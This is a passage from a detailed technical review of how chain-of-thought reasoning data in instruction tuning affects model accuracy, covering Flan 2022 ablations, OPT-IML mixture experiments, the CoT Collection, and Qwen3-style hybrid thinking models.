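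The full mixture's 35.2% with few-shot chains is a gain of roughly 8 points over about 27%. This is a fairer estimate of improved accuracy than the 23-point gap between 35.2% and 12.0%, most of which probably comes from unreadable responses. It is also an upper limit on what the reasoning data contributed, because Flan 2022 differs from Flan 2021 in many other ways. The full mixture beat Flan 2021 by 11 points even with few-shot direct answers, which involve no reasoning steps.

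A readable answer has some value to users, but learning to finish a chain of thought is a much smaller achievement than learning to reason about unfamiliar problems.

### Results with equal weights

The equal-weight experiment gives clearer evidence. Longpre and colleagues removed each of six sources in turn and reported a single score for each group of tasks. T0-SF is their name for the part of P3 not in Flan 2021.

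| Tuning data | Trained tasks | Reasoning suite | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, equal weights | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without Flan 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without T0-SF | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without Super-Natural Instructions | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without reasoning data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without program synthesis | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| Without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
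| All sources, chosen weights | 66.4 | 40.1 | 48.1 |

Removing the reasoning data lowered the score on the reasoning suite by 12.3 points. Removing any other single source lowered it by no more than 2.8 points, and in three cases raised it. Most of the suite's questions are arithmetic, so unreadable answers are a less obvious explanation for the drop, because a model that can't do the sums gains little from stating a number clearly.

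If "equal" means that each of the six sources had the same weight, the reasoning data made up about 17% of this mixture. In the last row, Longpre and colleagues used weights of their own choosing, presumably close to the 46%, 28% and 25% they report, with about 1% left for reasoning data. The score on the reasoning suite was only 1.3 points lower. A cut in the share from about 17% to about 1% would then have cost little, while removing the data altogether cost 12.3 points. This is the best sign in either experiment that a small share is enough, though it depends on two guesses about the weights. (Iyer and colleagues, who built the instruction-tuned model OPT-IML, tested the share directly.)

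Removing the reasoning data lowered the MMLU score by only 0.5 points, the same amount as removing either program synthesis or Super-Natural Instructions. The standard error of one score is about 0.4 points even with all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, and variation between training runs would add to that.

This is hard to reconcile with the weighted mixture, where removing the reasoning data lowered MMLU scores by 2.8 points zero-shot and 5.5 few-shot. If reasoning data improved exam performance generally, taking out 17% of the mixture should lower scores at least as much as taking out 1%. The experiments differ in other ways, and neither table shows how much results varied across repeated runs, so some of the larger loss may be due to chance. Even if the results are taken at face value, reasoning data contributed less to MMLU in the weighted mixture than input inversion, balanced weights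 or few-shot templates did.

### Overlap between training and test

The reasoning suite overlaps with the tuning data, so it is not a held-out test. GSM8K and StrategyQA are among the nine reasoning datasets that Kim and colleagues list. ECQA, also on the list, appears to consist of explanations for CommonsenseQA questions, so CommonsenseQA would be a third overlap. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* also describes SVAMP and ASDiv as tasks seen in tuning, though neither is on the list of nine. Even if the model never saw them, they contain arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K.

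Despite the overlap, Longpre and colleagues tested the model on new problems, because the validation sets they used are separate from the training examples. But those problems came in a familiar style, and the model had practised writing the kind of explanation each dataset uses. The 12.3-point loss therefore shows that training on worked examples of certain types of problem makes a model better at explaining and solving those types, but it does not show that the model acquired a general habit of reasoning.

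The absolute scores also deserve attention. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* breaks the results down by dataset for the 3-billion-parameter model with chains of thought:

| Test | T5, untuned | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.7 | 16.9 |
| ASDiv | 5.2 | 28.2 |
| SVAMP | 2.9 | 25.9 |
| StrategyQA | 45.9 | 64.6 |

StrategyQA raises the average well above the arithmetic scores because its answers are yes or no, so guessing would already score about 50%. After tuning, the model still got five out of six GSM8K problems wrong. Comparing it with the untuned model also doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning data, as an ablation would, because the gains come from everything in Flan 2022. The comparison does show how little arithmetic reasoning the model displayed before tuning.

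### Did reasoning data help in every setting?

Longpre and colleagues write that chain-of-thought tuning "appears beneficial across all our evaluation settings". This is true of the weighted mixture, where every score fell without the chain-of-thought data. In the equal-weight mixture, however, removing the data raised the score on trained tasks from 64.9% to 65.6%. That rise is too small to count as evidence of harm, but the MMLU loss in the same experiment is even smaller, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a benefit. It is safer to conclude that reasoning data clearly helped on problems like those it contained, probably helped the model give usable answers on BBH, and did no noticeable damage elsewhere.

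In a February 2023 blog post, Longpre and colleagues also said that combining zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts in training improves results with every kind of prompt. Their table has exceptions. Training without few-shot templates raised the zero-shot score on the reasoning suite from 35.8% to 38.9%, and on BBH with direct answers from 26.2% to 27.6%. In the abstract of the version published that summer, they changed the January preprint's "stronger" to the more careful "equivalent or stronger".

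Even the fully tuned model scored higher on few-shot BBH with direct answers (39.3%) than with chains of thought (35.2%). *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* reports the same pattern for all five sizes of Flan-T5 and for Flan-PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters. Only the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM did better with chains of thought, at 66.3% against 57.9%.

The zero-shot scores, by contrast, are higher with chains (33.9%) than with direct answers (26.2%). But the direct score is suspiciously close to guessing for a model that reached 39.3% when given a few examples of how to answer. Kim and colleagues avoided much of the formatting problem by taking the permitted option to which the model gave the highest probability. Scored this way, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 reached 37.1% zero-shot with direct answers and 34.1% with chains. Chains therefore probably looked better in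 the first set of zero-shot scores because the scoring missed some correct direct answers.

### How direct answers could suppress reasoning

The tendency towards short answers described earlier could extend to prompts that ask for steps. A model can begin its response with either an explanation or the answer. Training on each direct-answer example raises the probability that it begins with the answer, and so lowers the probability that it begins with an explanation.

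A simplified model of that choice shows why a few reasoning examples could make a large difference. Let q be the probability that the model begins with a reasoning step, and s the share of training examples that begin with one. If the model ignores what the prompt asks for, its average loss on the choice is

$$-\left[s\ln q + (1-s)\ln(1-q)\right],$$

which is lowest when q equals s. With a share of 1%, the model would begin with a reasoning step 1% of the time, and its average loss would be about 0.056. It can do better by paying attention to the prompt. If it makes q close to 1 when the prompt asks for steps and close to 0 when it doesn't, the loss approaches zero. The reasoning examples thus give training a reason to preserve, or create, a link between the request and the response.

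With no reasoning data, s is zero, and a model that never writes steps can reach the lowest possible loss. Training therefore doesn't reward it for responding differently when a prompt asks for steps. The model may keep some of what it learned in pretraining, especially after a short tuning run, but tuning doesn't reinforce it. On this account, going from 0% to 1% reasoning data matters far more than going from 1% to 17%, which fits the equal-weight results. In the earlier formula, reasoning data would keep f, the share of responses with a chain, from collapsing on prompts that call for one.

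Longpre and colleagues did not measure f, so their experiments can't confirm this. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang later measured something close to f in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026). They used four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that developers had already trained to write a reasoning trace, set off by markers, before each answer. They tuned these models on chemistry questions whose targets had no trace. At regular intervals, they recorded how many responses contained a complete trace and how accurate those responses were.

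Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy there rose to between 50% and 57%. For Qwen3-8B, the effect spread to GSM8K, which was not in the tuning data. Only 60% of its responses still had a valid trace, and overall accuracy was 80%, but the responses with a trace were right 98% of the time. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

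$$0.80 = 0.60 \times 0.98 + 0.40 \times d,$$

so responses without a valid trace were right about 53% of the time. The model may have dropped the trace more often on harder problems, which would exaggerate the contrast. Still, its remaining reasoning was almost always successful, so the main change was in how often it reasoned.

Twist and colleagues then tested the cause by changing the loss. They put an empty trace in each target but excluded it from the loss, so the model learned the chemistry answers without being rewarded for leaving the trace empty. Qwen3-8B still produced valid traces at a high rate on GSM8K, and it produced many more on chemistry than it did after ordinary tuning. Because the questions and answers were the same, this is good evidence that rewarding empty traces had suppressed reasoning.

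Adding real traces written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also usually worked. Llama-R1-8B's rate of valid traces on GSM8K had fallen to 58% under its usual format. With the added traces, the model produced valid traces nearly 100% of the time on all three of the study's tests. This is the closest parallel to adding reasoning data to Flan, although here every example received a trace.

The effect varied from model to model. Nemotron-7B lost its traces on chemistry but kept nearly all of them on GSM8K, so suppression in one subject does not necessarily spread to another. Olmo-3-7B mostly failed by starting traces it did not finish. After training on GPT-5-mini's traces, it produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K questions, compared with 45% after ordinary tuning in its usual format. The chemistry targets also included an explanation before the answer, so the models may have continued to show reasoning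 outside the markers even when they produced no valid trace.

A small share of reasoning data did not fully prevent the problem in Flan-T5. Kim and colleagues found that the model often wrote no reasoning even after "Let's think step by step", and they blamed the imbalance between nine reasoning datasets and 1,827 other tasks. They had to force it to write at least eight tokens before answering. (Their own remedy was to tune it on 1.84 million more explanations.)

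Forcing the models to write a chain also allows their accuracy to be compared when they do. On zero-shot BBH with forced chains, the untuned 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 26.7%, and T0, which was tuned from the same base model mostly on short answers, scored 26.6%. Flan-T5 scored 34.1%. Direct-answer tuning did not make T0's chains less accurate than the base model's, but both models scored about as well as guessing would, so accuracy could hardly have fallen.

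That limits how far suppression can explain the T5 results. The models that Twist and colleagues studied could already reason well, whereas the untuned T5 solved fewer than 3% of GSM8K problems with chains of thought. Its pretraining on filling in missing text may have left it poor at writing long answers, which would have hidden some of its reasoning ability. Otherwise, reasoning data must have taught it much of its later arithmetic skill. Suppression is a better explanation for a model like PaLM 540B, which solved more than half of GSM8K from a few worked examples before any instruction tuning.

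## Other models and other amounts of reasoning data

The results of Longpre and colleagues suggest that about 1% reasoning data is enough, but this interpretation depends on guesses about their mixture weights. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) set the share directly. They tuned the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's family of openly available base models, on mixtures with 0%, 1%, 2% and 4% reasoning data. OPT is a decoder-only model like GPT-3 and PaLM, so the experiment also tests whether the finding extends beyond T5.

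### Four amounts of reasoning data

The reasoning data came from 14 datasets, including the nine in Flan 2022. Iyer and colleagues kept two of them, GSM8K and StrategyQA, out of the tuning data and used them as the reasoning test. This test is stricter than the reasoning suite of Longpre and colleagues, which overlapped with the tuning data, but the OPT models still trained on similar material, such as the mathematics problems in AQuA. To make room for the reasoning data, the researchers reduced the share of Super-Natural Instructions, which otherwise supplied 40% of the mixture. Each cell in the table gives the zero-shot score, then the five-shot score.

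| Test | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (GSM8K and StrategyQA) | 2.4 / 22.0 | 31.3 / 32.0 | 30.0 / 31.1 | 30.5 / 30.8 |
| Cause and effect | 58.5 / 61.0 | 60.8 / 61.8 | 61.4 / 63.0 | 59.9 / 63.7 |
| Word analogy | 12.7 / 51.5 | 14.9 / 55.2 | 14.5 / 61.9 | 14.7 / 54.7 |
| Stereotype detection | 53.8 / 79.8 | 55.9 / 80.9 | 50.9 / 81.3 | 51.0 / 82.3 |
| Toxicity detection | 61.5 / 59.3 | 62.3 / 67.7 | 57.1 / 60.8 | 59.4 / 57.7 |
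| MMLU | 40.9 / 36.8 | 40.6 / 36.4 | 38.7 / 35.9 | 40.6 / 33.2 |

Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the reasoning score rose from 12.2 without reasoning data to 31.6 with 1%. It was about a point lower with 2% and 4%.

However, this score does not measure accuracy. It is Rouge-L, which measures how many words the model's text shares with a reference text in the same order. If the reference has m words, the model's text has n, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has ℓ, the score is

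$$F = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}.$$

For the reasoning datasets, the reference is a worked solution. The solution to the baker's problem from earlier has 18 words, counting numbers but not symbols. A model that gives only the correct answer, "15", shares one word with it and scores 2/19, or about 11%. A model that writes out the whole solution but puts 13 in both places where 15 belongs shares 16 words and scores 89%, almost 80 points more than the model that answered correctly.

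A correct one-word answer scores 2.5% against an 80-word solution, so the zero-shot score of 2.4 is about what short answers would produce. The rise to 31.3 is good evidence that the model began to write explanations when the prompt asked for them, which raises f in the earlier formula. It is almost no evidence about c, the accuracy of those explanations. With five worked examples to imitate, the model without reasoning data already scored 22.0, and reasoning data added only 10 points.

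Iyer and colleagues tuned their final OPT models on all 1,991 tasks in their collection, including the reasoning data, and tested them on BBH with three examples in the prompt, scoring exact answers. The 30-billion-parameter model rose from 28.4% to 30.9% and the 175-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 35.7%. The 11-billion-parameter T5 gained far more from a similar number of tasks, rising from 29.5% to 45.3% as Flan-T5. Iyer and colleagues point out that OPT was pretrained on 180 billion tokens and T5 on about a trillion, but the models differ in too many other ways to single out the cause.

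Iyer and colleagues used 1% reasoning data in their final models because it gave the best average over all their tests. They also reported gains on cause and effect, word analogy, and stereotype and toxicity detection, some of which shrank at higher percentages. These gains are less secure than the one on reasoning. When the researchers changed only the cap on how many examples each dataset could contribute, zero-shot stereotype detection varied between 47.9 and 60.2 with no clear pattern. A two-point gain is well within that range. The five-shot gain of 8.4 points on toxicity detection is larger, but the model without reasoning data scored unusually low, at 59.3, while all nine models in the cap experiment scored between 64.0 and 70.0.

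Excluding the reasoning test, 1% reasoning data raised the average zero-shot score by about 0.5 points, while 2% and 4% lowered it slightly. MMLU scores didn't improve with any amount tested. The experiment supports using a small share mainly because larger shares brought no further benefit, but it doesn't show whether less than 1% would also have been enough.

### How a separator suppressed reasoning

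Iyer and colleagues also found a clear case of suppression. To help OPT learn more from solved examples in a prompt, they added such examples to some of the training prompts. In the mildest version, 92.5% of the training prompts had no solved examples. The mixture had no separate reasoning data, and most of its targets were short.

After this training, the five-shot reasoning score was 3.3, compared with 18.3 for a model tuned without solved examples. The model tended to give short answers even when all five examples in the prompt contained worked solutions. Iyer and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to the separator between examples, which was three line breaks. When they used two line breaks instead, the score rose to 9.7. The score of a second model, which had seen solved examples in about a third of its training prompts, rose from 5.2 to 15.1.

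The models' parameters were the same in both tests, so the models could still produce at least some of the missing behaviour, and the familiar separator had been triggering short answers. The problem extended beyond reasoning, since the first model's five-shot score on word analogy also recovered from 36.5 to 55.8.

Changing the loss avoided most of the damage. The loss ordinarily covers only the target of the last example. The alternative version also covered the answer to the first solved example and the full text of the examples after it, so the model had to predict questions as well as answers. The model trained this way scored 20.7 on five-shot reasoning.

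Ordinary text had a similar effect. When Iyer and colleagues made 5% of the training updates on text from OPT's pretraining corpus, the five-shot reasoning score rose from 20.4 to 28.3, a gain of 7.9 points, compared with 10 from reasoning data in the earlier experiment. The added text probably preserved OPT's tendency to continue whatever pattern the prompt contained, including a worked solution. It is unlikely that such a small amount of web text taught OPT to solve word problems.

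But the zero-shot score stayed at 2.6, because web text does not pair instructions to reason with responses that do so. This suggests that reasoning data both preserved OPT's tendency to write at length, which other long text can also do, and taught it to write out its reasoning when instructed to. Rouge-L is a reasonable measure here because the question is whether the model writes explanations, not whether they are right.

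Changing only the weights of the direct-answer collections also moved the five-shot reasoning score between 13.1 and 23.4, a range as large as the five-shot gain from adding reasoning data. The lowest score came from a mixture that took 45% of its data from the collection of prompts used to train T0. Iyer and colleagues still chose those weights for their final models because that mixture worked well on other tests.

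### Machine-written reasoning for 1,060 tasks

Human-written reasoning was scarce in 2023, so Kim and colleagues generated more with Codex, an OpenAI model. Their CoT Collection adds 1.84 million explanations to examples from 1,060 of the Flan 2022 tasks. For each of 26 task families, they wrote six to eight sample explanations by hand and put them in the prompt. They gave Codex the correct answer before asking for an explanation, which produced better explanations because Codex did not have to solve the problem. Arithmetic explanations were still often poor, and the researchers filtered the output. They left out sentiment analysis and a few other kinds of task because the explanations were short and uninformative.

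They then tuned Flan-T5 further on this data and called the result CoT-T5. They also tuned the original T5 on the same data, without Flan tuning first. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on BBH.

| Model | 3B, chains | 3B, direct | 11B, chains | 11B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 34.06 | 37.14 | 38.57 | 40.99 |
| CoT-T5 | 38.40 | 36.18 | 42.20 | 42.56 |
| T5 tuned on the CoT Collection only | 37.95 | 35.52 | 40.02 | 38.76 |

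At 3 billion parameters, the extra reasoning data raised accuracy with chains by 4.3 points and lowered accuracy with direct answers by 1.0. At 11 billion, both rose, by 3.6 and 1.6 points. (The paper's abstract gives the larger model's gain as 2.60, which is the average of the two.)

The eight-token minimum applied to both models, and on multiple-choice tasks the scoring always selected one of the permitted options. These two rules remove most of the effect of missing chains and unreadable answers, so these gains for CoT-T5 with chains of thought did not come simply from reasoning more often.

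Yet eight tokens is short for a chain of thought. "Four trays of 6 rolls make 24 rolls" is about that long, and it is only the first step of a two-step problem. If Flan-T5 stopped near the minimum while CoT-T5 wrote a full explanation, part of the gain could still come from the difference in length. Comparing output lengths would help to settle this.

T5 tuned only on the CoT Collection was trained to give an explanation before every answer. It scored 11.3 points higher than the untuned 3-billion-parameter T5 when it wrote a chain of thought, and 8.6 points higher when it answered directly, so about three quarters of the improvement appeared even without written steps. The model may have learned more about the tasks, or become better at choosing among options, in ways that don't depend on written reasoning.

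CoT-T5 scores modestly higher than Flan-T5 when each model uses its better answer format. At 3 billion parameters, Flan-T5 scored 37.14% with direct answers, and CoT-T5's best score was 38.40%. At 11 billion, Flan-T5 scored 40.99% and CoT-T5 scored 42.56%, both with direct answers.

CoT-T5 also had more training than Flan-T5, which could have helped by itself. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because the version that skipped the Flan stage still beat Flan-T5 at both sizes when using chains of thought, although the CoT Collection has about an eighth as many examples as Flan 2022. A closer control would train Flan-T5 on the same additional examples with direct answers.

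The extra data improved the 11-billion-parameter model's chains on average, but not on every BBH task where reasoning in steps should help. With chains, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.6% on judging whether logical expressions are true, and from 28.8% to 41.8% on tracking three objects as people swap them. With five objects, CoT-T5 scored 20.0%, the same as guessing. On logical deduction about the order of three objects, its accuracy with chains fell from 66.4% to 55.4%, while its direct answers were right 75.0% of the time.

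### More tasks or more examples

Kim and colleagues also tuned Flan-T5 on smaller samples of reasoning data. On BBH with chain-of-thought prompting, 10,000 examples spread over the 1,060 tasks (about nine per task) gave better results than 180,000 examples from the nine datasets with human-written explanations (about 20,000 per dataset).

Kim and colleagues prefer variety as the explanation, which is plausible, but the two sets of examples also differ in authorship and style. Flan-T5 had already trained on the nine datasets, so the 180,000 examples were mostly repetition, whereas the Codex explanations were new. The result is strong evidence that more of the same reasoning data adds little, but weaker evidence that variety alone made the difference.

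In the OPT experiments, adding more varied tuning tasks without reasoning data did not improve reasoning. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of tasks from 16 to 1,531, the average zero-shot score over all their tests rose from 28.7 to 44.7, but the zero-shot reasoning score fell from 4.5 to 2.6. The five-shot reasoning score varied between 13.5 and 21.6 without a trend.

Reasoning data had a large relative effect on mathematics in other languages. Kim and colleagues measured this with MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems. They started with mT5, a multilingual version of T5, and mT0, which is mT5 after instruction tuning in many languages. They used ChatGPT to translate 60,000 to 80,000 examples from the CoT Collection into each of five languages, and tuned a separate model for each language. The table gives zero-shot accuracy with chains of thought.

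| Language | Flan-T5 3B | Flan-T5 11B | mT5 3.7B | mT0 3.7B | mT5 with reasoning data | mT0 with reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| Chinese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Russian | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| French | 7.2 | 13.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 15.6 |

Flan-T5 probably scored zero in Korean, Chinese and Japanese because it could hardly read the questions, rather than because it failed to reason. T5's vocabulary comes from English, French, German and Romanian text and lacks most Korean, Chinese and Japanese characters. The multilingual models are a fairer test of reasoning data. It raised mT0's score from 0.0% to 7.6% in Korean and from 7.2% to 15.6% in French, although mT0 still got at least five out of six problems wrong in every language.

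The tuned models had also practised writing in the target language and ending an explanation with an answer that the scoring program could find, which may explain part of these gains. Training on direct answers to the same translated problems would have shown how much the explanations contributed.

### Adding direct answers to models that reason

By 2025, many developers were instead training models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer, and then had to teach them to respond briefly when a user did not want to wait. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba trained one model to do both.

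The larger Qwen3 models went through four stages of training after pretraining. Alibaba first tuned them on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to hard problems. The third stage, called thinking mode fusion, tuned them on a mix of long reasoning and direct responses. Alibaba generated the long reasoning with the second-stage model so that further tuning would not damage what the model had learned. The direct responses covered many kinds of task, including coding and creative writing. A flag in the prompt set the mode, and direct responses began with an empty thinking block. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following the flag.

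The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after the second, third and fourth stages.

| Test | Stage 2, thinking | Stage 3, thinking | Stage 3, non-thinking | Stage 4, thinking | Stage 4, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 28.5 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 65.7 | 31.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
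| CounterFactQA (spotting false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 64.3 | 68.1 | 66.4 |

The fusion stage lowered thinking-mode scores by one or two points on the hardest reasoning tests and raised them on most others. Alibaba's researchers suspected that training on a broader range of tasks caused the losses, which they accepted for the sake of versatility. The broader range could equally explain the gains, because this third stage changed the tasks as well as the format. On a test that switches modes during a conversation, the model scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth, so tuning on both kinds of response did not by itself make switching reliable.

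The Qwen3 report doesn't give the ratio of long reasoning to direct responses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several ratios in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 80,000 mathematics examples, varying the share with long reasoning from a fifth to two thirds. In a separate experiment, they kept the share at roughly 5 in 9 and varied the total number of examples. The table shows the thinking-mode scores from both experiments, sorted by the approximate number of long-reasoning examples.

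| Long-reasoning examples | All examples | Share | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 20,000 | 56% | 83.2 | 18.3 |
| 16,000 | 80,000 | 20% | 83.1 | 20.6 |
| 22,000 | 40,000 | 56% | 85.5 | 19.3 |
| 27,000 | 80,000 | 33% | 84.7 | 25.0 |
| 44,000 | 80,000 | 56% | 85.9 | 27.7 |
| 53,000 | 80,000 | 67% | 86.6 | 31.3 |
| 78,000 | 140,000 | 56% | 86.6 | 36.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adding direct responses leaves accuracy in thinking mode largely unaffected. This is roughly true for Qwen on MATH-500, but on the harder AIME problems its accuracy fell from 31.3% to 20.6% as the share of long reasoning went from two thirds to a fifth. Accuracy fell further for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 78.0% to 69.6% on MATH-500 and from 19.3% to 5.3% on AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so individual differences are uncertain, but both models had their lowest accuracy in thinking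 mode at the smallest share of long reasoning on every test.

Sorted this way, the results follow the number of long-reasoning examples much more closely than their share of the data. A model trained on 16,000 such examples, which made up 20% of its data, did about as well as models trained on 11,000 or 22,000, where the share was 56%. This differs from the OPT results, where raising the share of reasoning data from 1% to 4% changed nothing. One reason may be that a few examples are enough to make a model write explanations, while solving competition problems improves with more examples. The OPT results were also measured with Rouge-L, which could not have detected an improvement in accuracy.

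A larger share of direct responses in the data made the non-thinking mode briefer. On MATH-500, Qwen's average response in that mode fell from 1,121 tokens to 761 when the share rose from one third to two thirds, and its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 66.8%. When direct responses made up four fifths of the data, the average length was 789 tokens and accuracy was 61.2%. A moderate majority of direct responses worked best for this mode, though thinking mode then did somewhat worse on hard problems.

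### Reasoning in the non-thinking mode

A model in non-thinking mode can still reason in its visible response instead of answering directly. Turning thinking off only empties the block where long reasoning normally goes, and the example prompt that Wang and colleagues show includes an instruction to reason step by step. When they used another model to judge non-thinking responses from three Qwen3 models, it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

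A model's score in non-thinking mode may still depend on long reasoning. Wang and colleagues tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on both thinking and direct responses, and another on direct responses alone. In non-thinking mode, the first copy scored 77.4% on MATH-500 with an average of 2,971 tokens, and the second scored 53.1% with 430. The first also used words such as "wait" and "hmm" more than 64,000 times over the whole evaluation, while the second never used them. Long reasoning had carried over into the first copy's non-thinking mode and probably accounted for much of its higher score.

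Wang and colleagues tried to stop reasoning from leaking into non-thinking responses. They found that training on long reasoning first and mixing in direct responses later made non-thinking responses shorter than mixing from the start. With 80,000 examples, the average length on MATH-500 fell from 1,086 to 640 tokens, but accuracy also fell, from 63.2% to 51.9%. With 140,000 examples, the length fell from 776 to 586 tokens and accuracy hardly changed, so with enough data a model can learn to be brief without losing accuracy.

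Some of the benefit of reasoning data may remain even when the model writes less. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) trains models on responses with long reasoning and then runs them with thinking off. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91.0% on GSM8K, with accuracy comparable to a thinking model's while using about a third of the tokens. In the same experiments, training on the answers alone did not bring the improvement. This resembles the T5 result, where training on explanations also improved direct answers, although the Qwen responses could still include some steps.

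### Pairing the two kinds of response

Developers disagree about whether training data should include both a thinking and a non-thinking response to the same question. Wang and colleagues found that using different questions for the two kinds of response shortened Qwen's non-thinking responses on MATH-500 from 1,438 to 943 tokens with 40,000 examples, at almost the same accuracy. With 80,000 examples, however, non-thinking accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.1%. For Llama, pairing the responses made little difference to length. The researchers' final recipe used paired questions because this gave them more training examples.

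*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, notes that developers use different ratios of reasoning data to ordinary instruction data, and that the ratio can strongly affect control over whether a model reasons at length or answers directly. To avoid testing many ratios, SK Telecom tuned one model on ordinary instructions and another on reasoning, then took a weighted average of their parameters. It tuned the merged model on prompts that were each paired with a long response and a direct one.

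Later that year, SK Telecom dropped the merging step. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a single model on paired responses, with about 13 tokens of long reasoning data for every token of direct data. If each prompt has one response of each kind, long reasoning makes up half of the examples but about 93% of the target tokens. SK Telecom's researchers found that with such an imbalance, long reasoning could dominate training and make the model think even with thinking turned off.

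They argue that pairing stops the model from choosing a mode by the kind of question. If mathematics problems always come with long reasoning and casual questions never do, the model can fit the training data without using the flag. Wang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so the topic could not indicate the mode. This may explain why pairing looked unhelpful there, and suggests the two findings apply to different kinds of mixture.

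### Alibaba's change of course

Alibaba dropped the combined model within three months. In July 2025 it announced that it would train separate thinking and non-thinking models to get the best quality from each, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The software developer Simon Willison called the split a reversal of the April release in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise lists a small Qwen3 thinking model from that July as having no switch between modes.

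The model performed slightly worse in thinking mode after the fusion stage, which is consistent with Alibaba's explanation. But the combined model had also trained on more kinds of tasks, so this does not show that separate training would have prevented the decline.

The switch later returned. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests models from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 series, including Qwen3.7-Max, with thinking both on and off.

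## How far the gains reach beyond reasoning

Training on reasoning data makes models better at mathematics but helps much less with other abilities. Exam scores often rise too, but they rise at least as much after training on direct answers. In some studies, models became worse at programming, following instructions or refusing harmful requests, though several of the largest drops probably occurred because the models answered in the wrong format. Two studies of Flan-PaLM, on medicine and on agreement with users, measured only the overall effect of instruction tuning, because neither removed the reasoning data.

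### What a fair control looks like

A model tuned on reasoning data learns from the written steps, but it also gets extra training on the questions and answers and practises one form of response. To measure what the steps contribute, researchers can tune a second copy of the base model on the same questions and answers without the rationales. For the baker's problem, the first copy would learn to write the whole solution, while the second would learn to write only "15".

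It is hard to give both copies the same amount of training. Suppose again that a worked solution has 60 tokens and a direct answer has three. One pass through 10,000 examples gives the first copy 600,000 target tokens and the second only 30,000, so the first may change more because it has more text to learn. If the number of tokens is matched instead, the second copy sees every example 20 times and might memorise them. It is safest to run the experiment both ways. Researchers also need to test both copies with and without chains, and to accept a correct answer in any form.

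Extra training can shift scores even when the data stay the same. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tuned Flan-PaLM models for another 1,000 steps on their original instruction data as a control. Changes on MMLU and BBH ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.7. With chain-of-thought prompts, one 62-billion-parameter model lost 4.7 points on MMLU. A difference of two or three points between a model and its further-tuned version is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any particular ingredient in the tuning data.

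### Which tasks benefit from written steps

If chains of thought don't help with a task, reasoning data can't help much by making a model write them more often. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct answers. Across the 1,218 comparisons in those papers, chains raised average scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chains and 56.1 without.

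The researchers then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Chains of thought raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but made little or no difference on most tests of common sense, language understanding and reading. Exceptions included StrategyQA, where 10 of the 14 models improved significantly. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. This criterion can also capture questions that the model answered with a calculation but that didn't plainly require one.

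Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution by having models write a short Python program as a plan for each GSM8K problem. A model then either answered directly from the program, worked through it step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Having the plan usually accounted for less than half of the benefit. Working through the program gave much better results, and using the interpreter was better still in most cases. This supports the earlier account of why chains help with calculation.

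By the earlier formula, if tuning changes only f, the share of answers with a chain, accuracy changes by the increase in f times (c − d), the advantage of chains over direct answers. Raising f from 10% to 95% would add about 10.5 points on the average mathematics task in the survey, but only 0.6 points outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. A large gain on factual questions therefore needs another explanation, such as that the model has learned more or has become better at giving a readable answer. These figures come from prompting, however, and a model trained to reason at length could benefit on a wider range of tasks.

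### One dataset at a time

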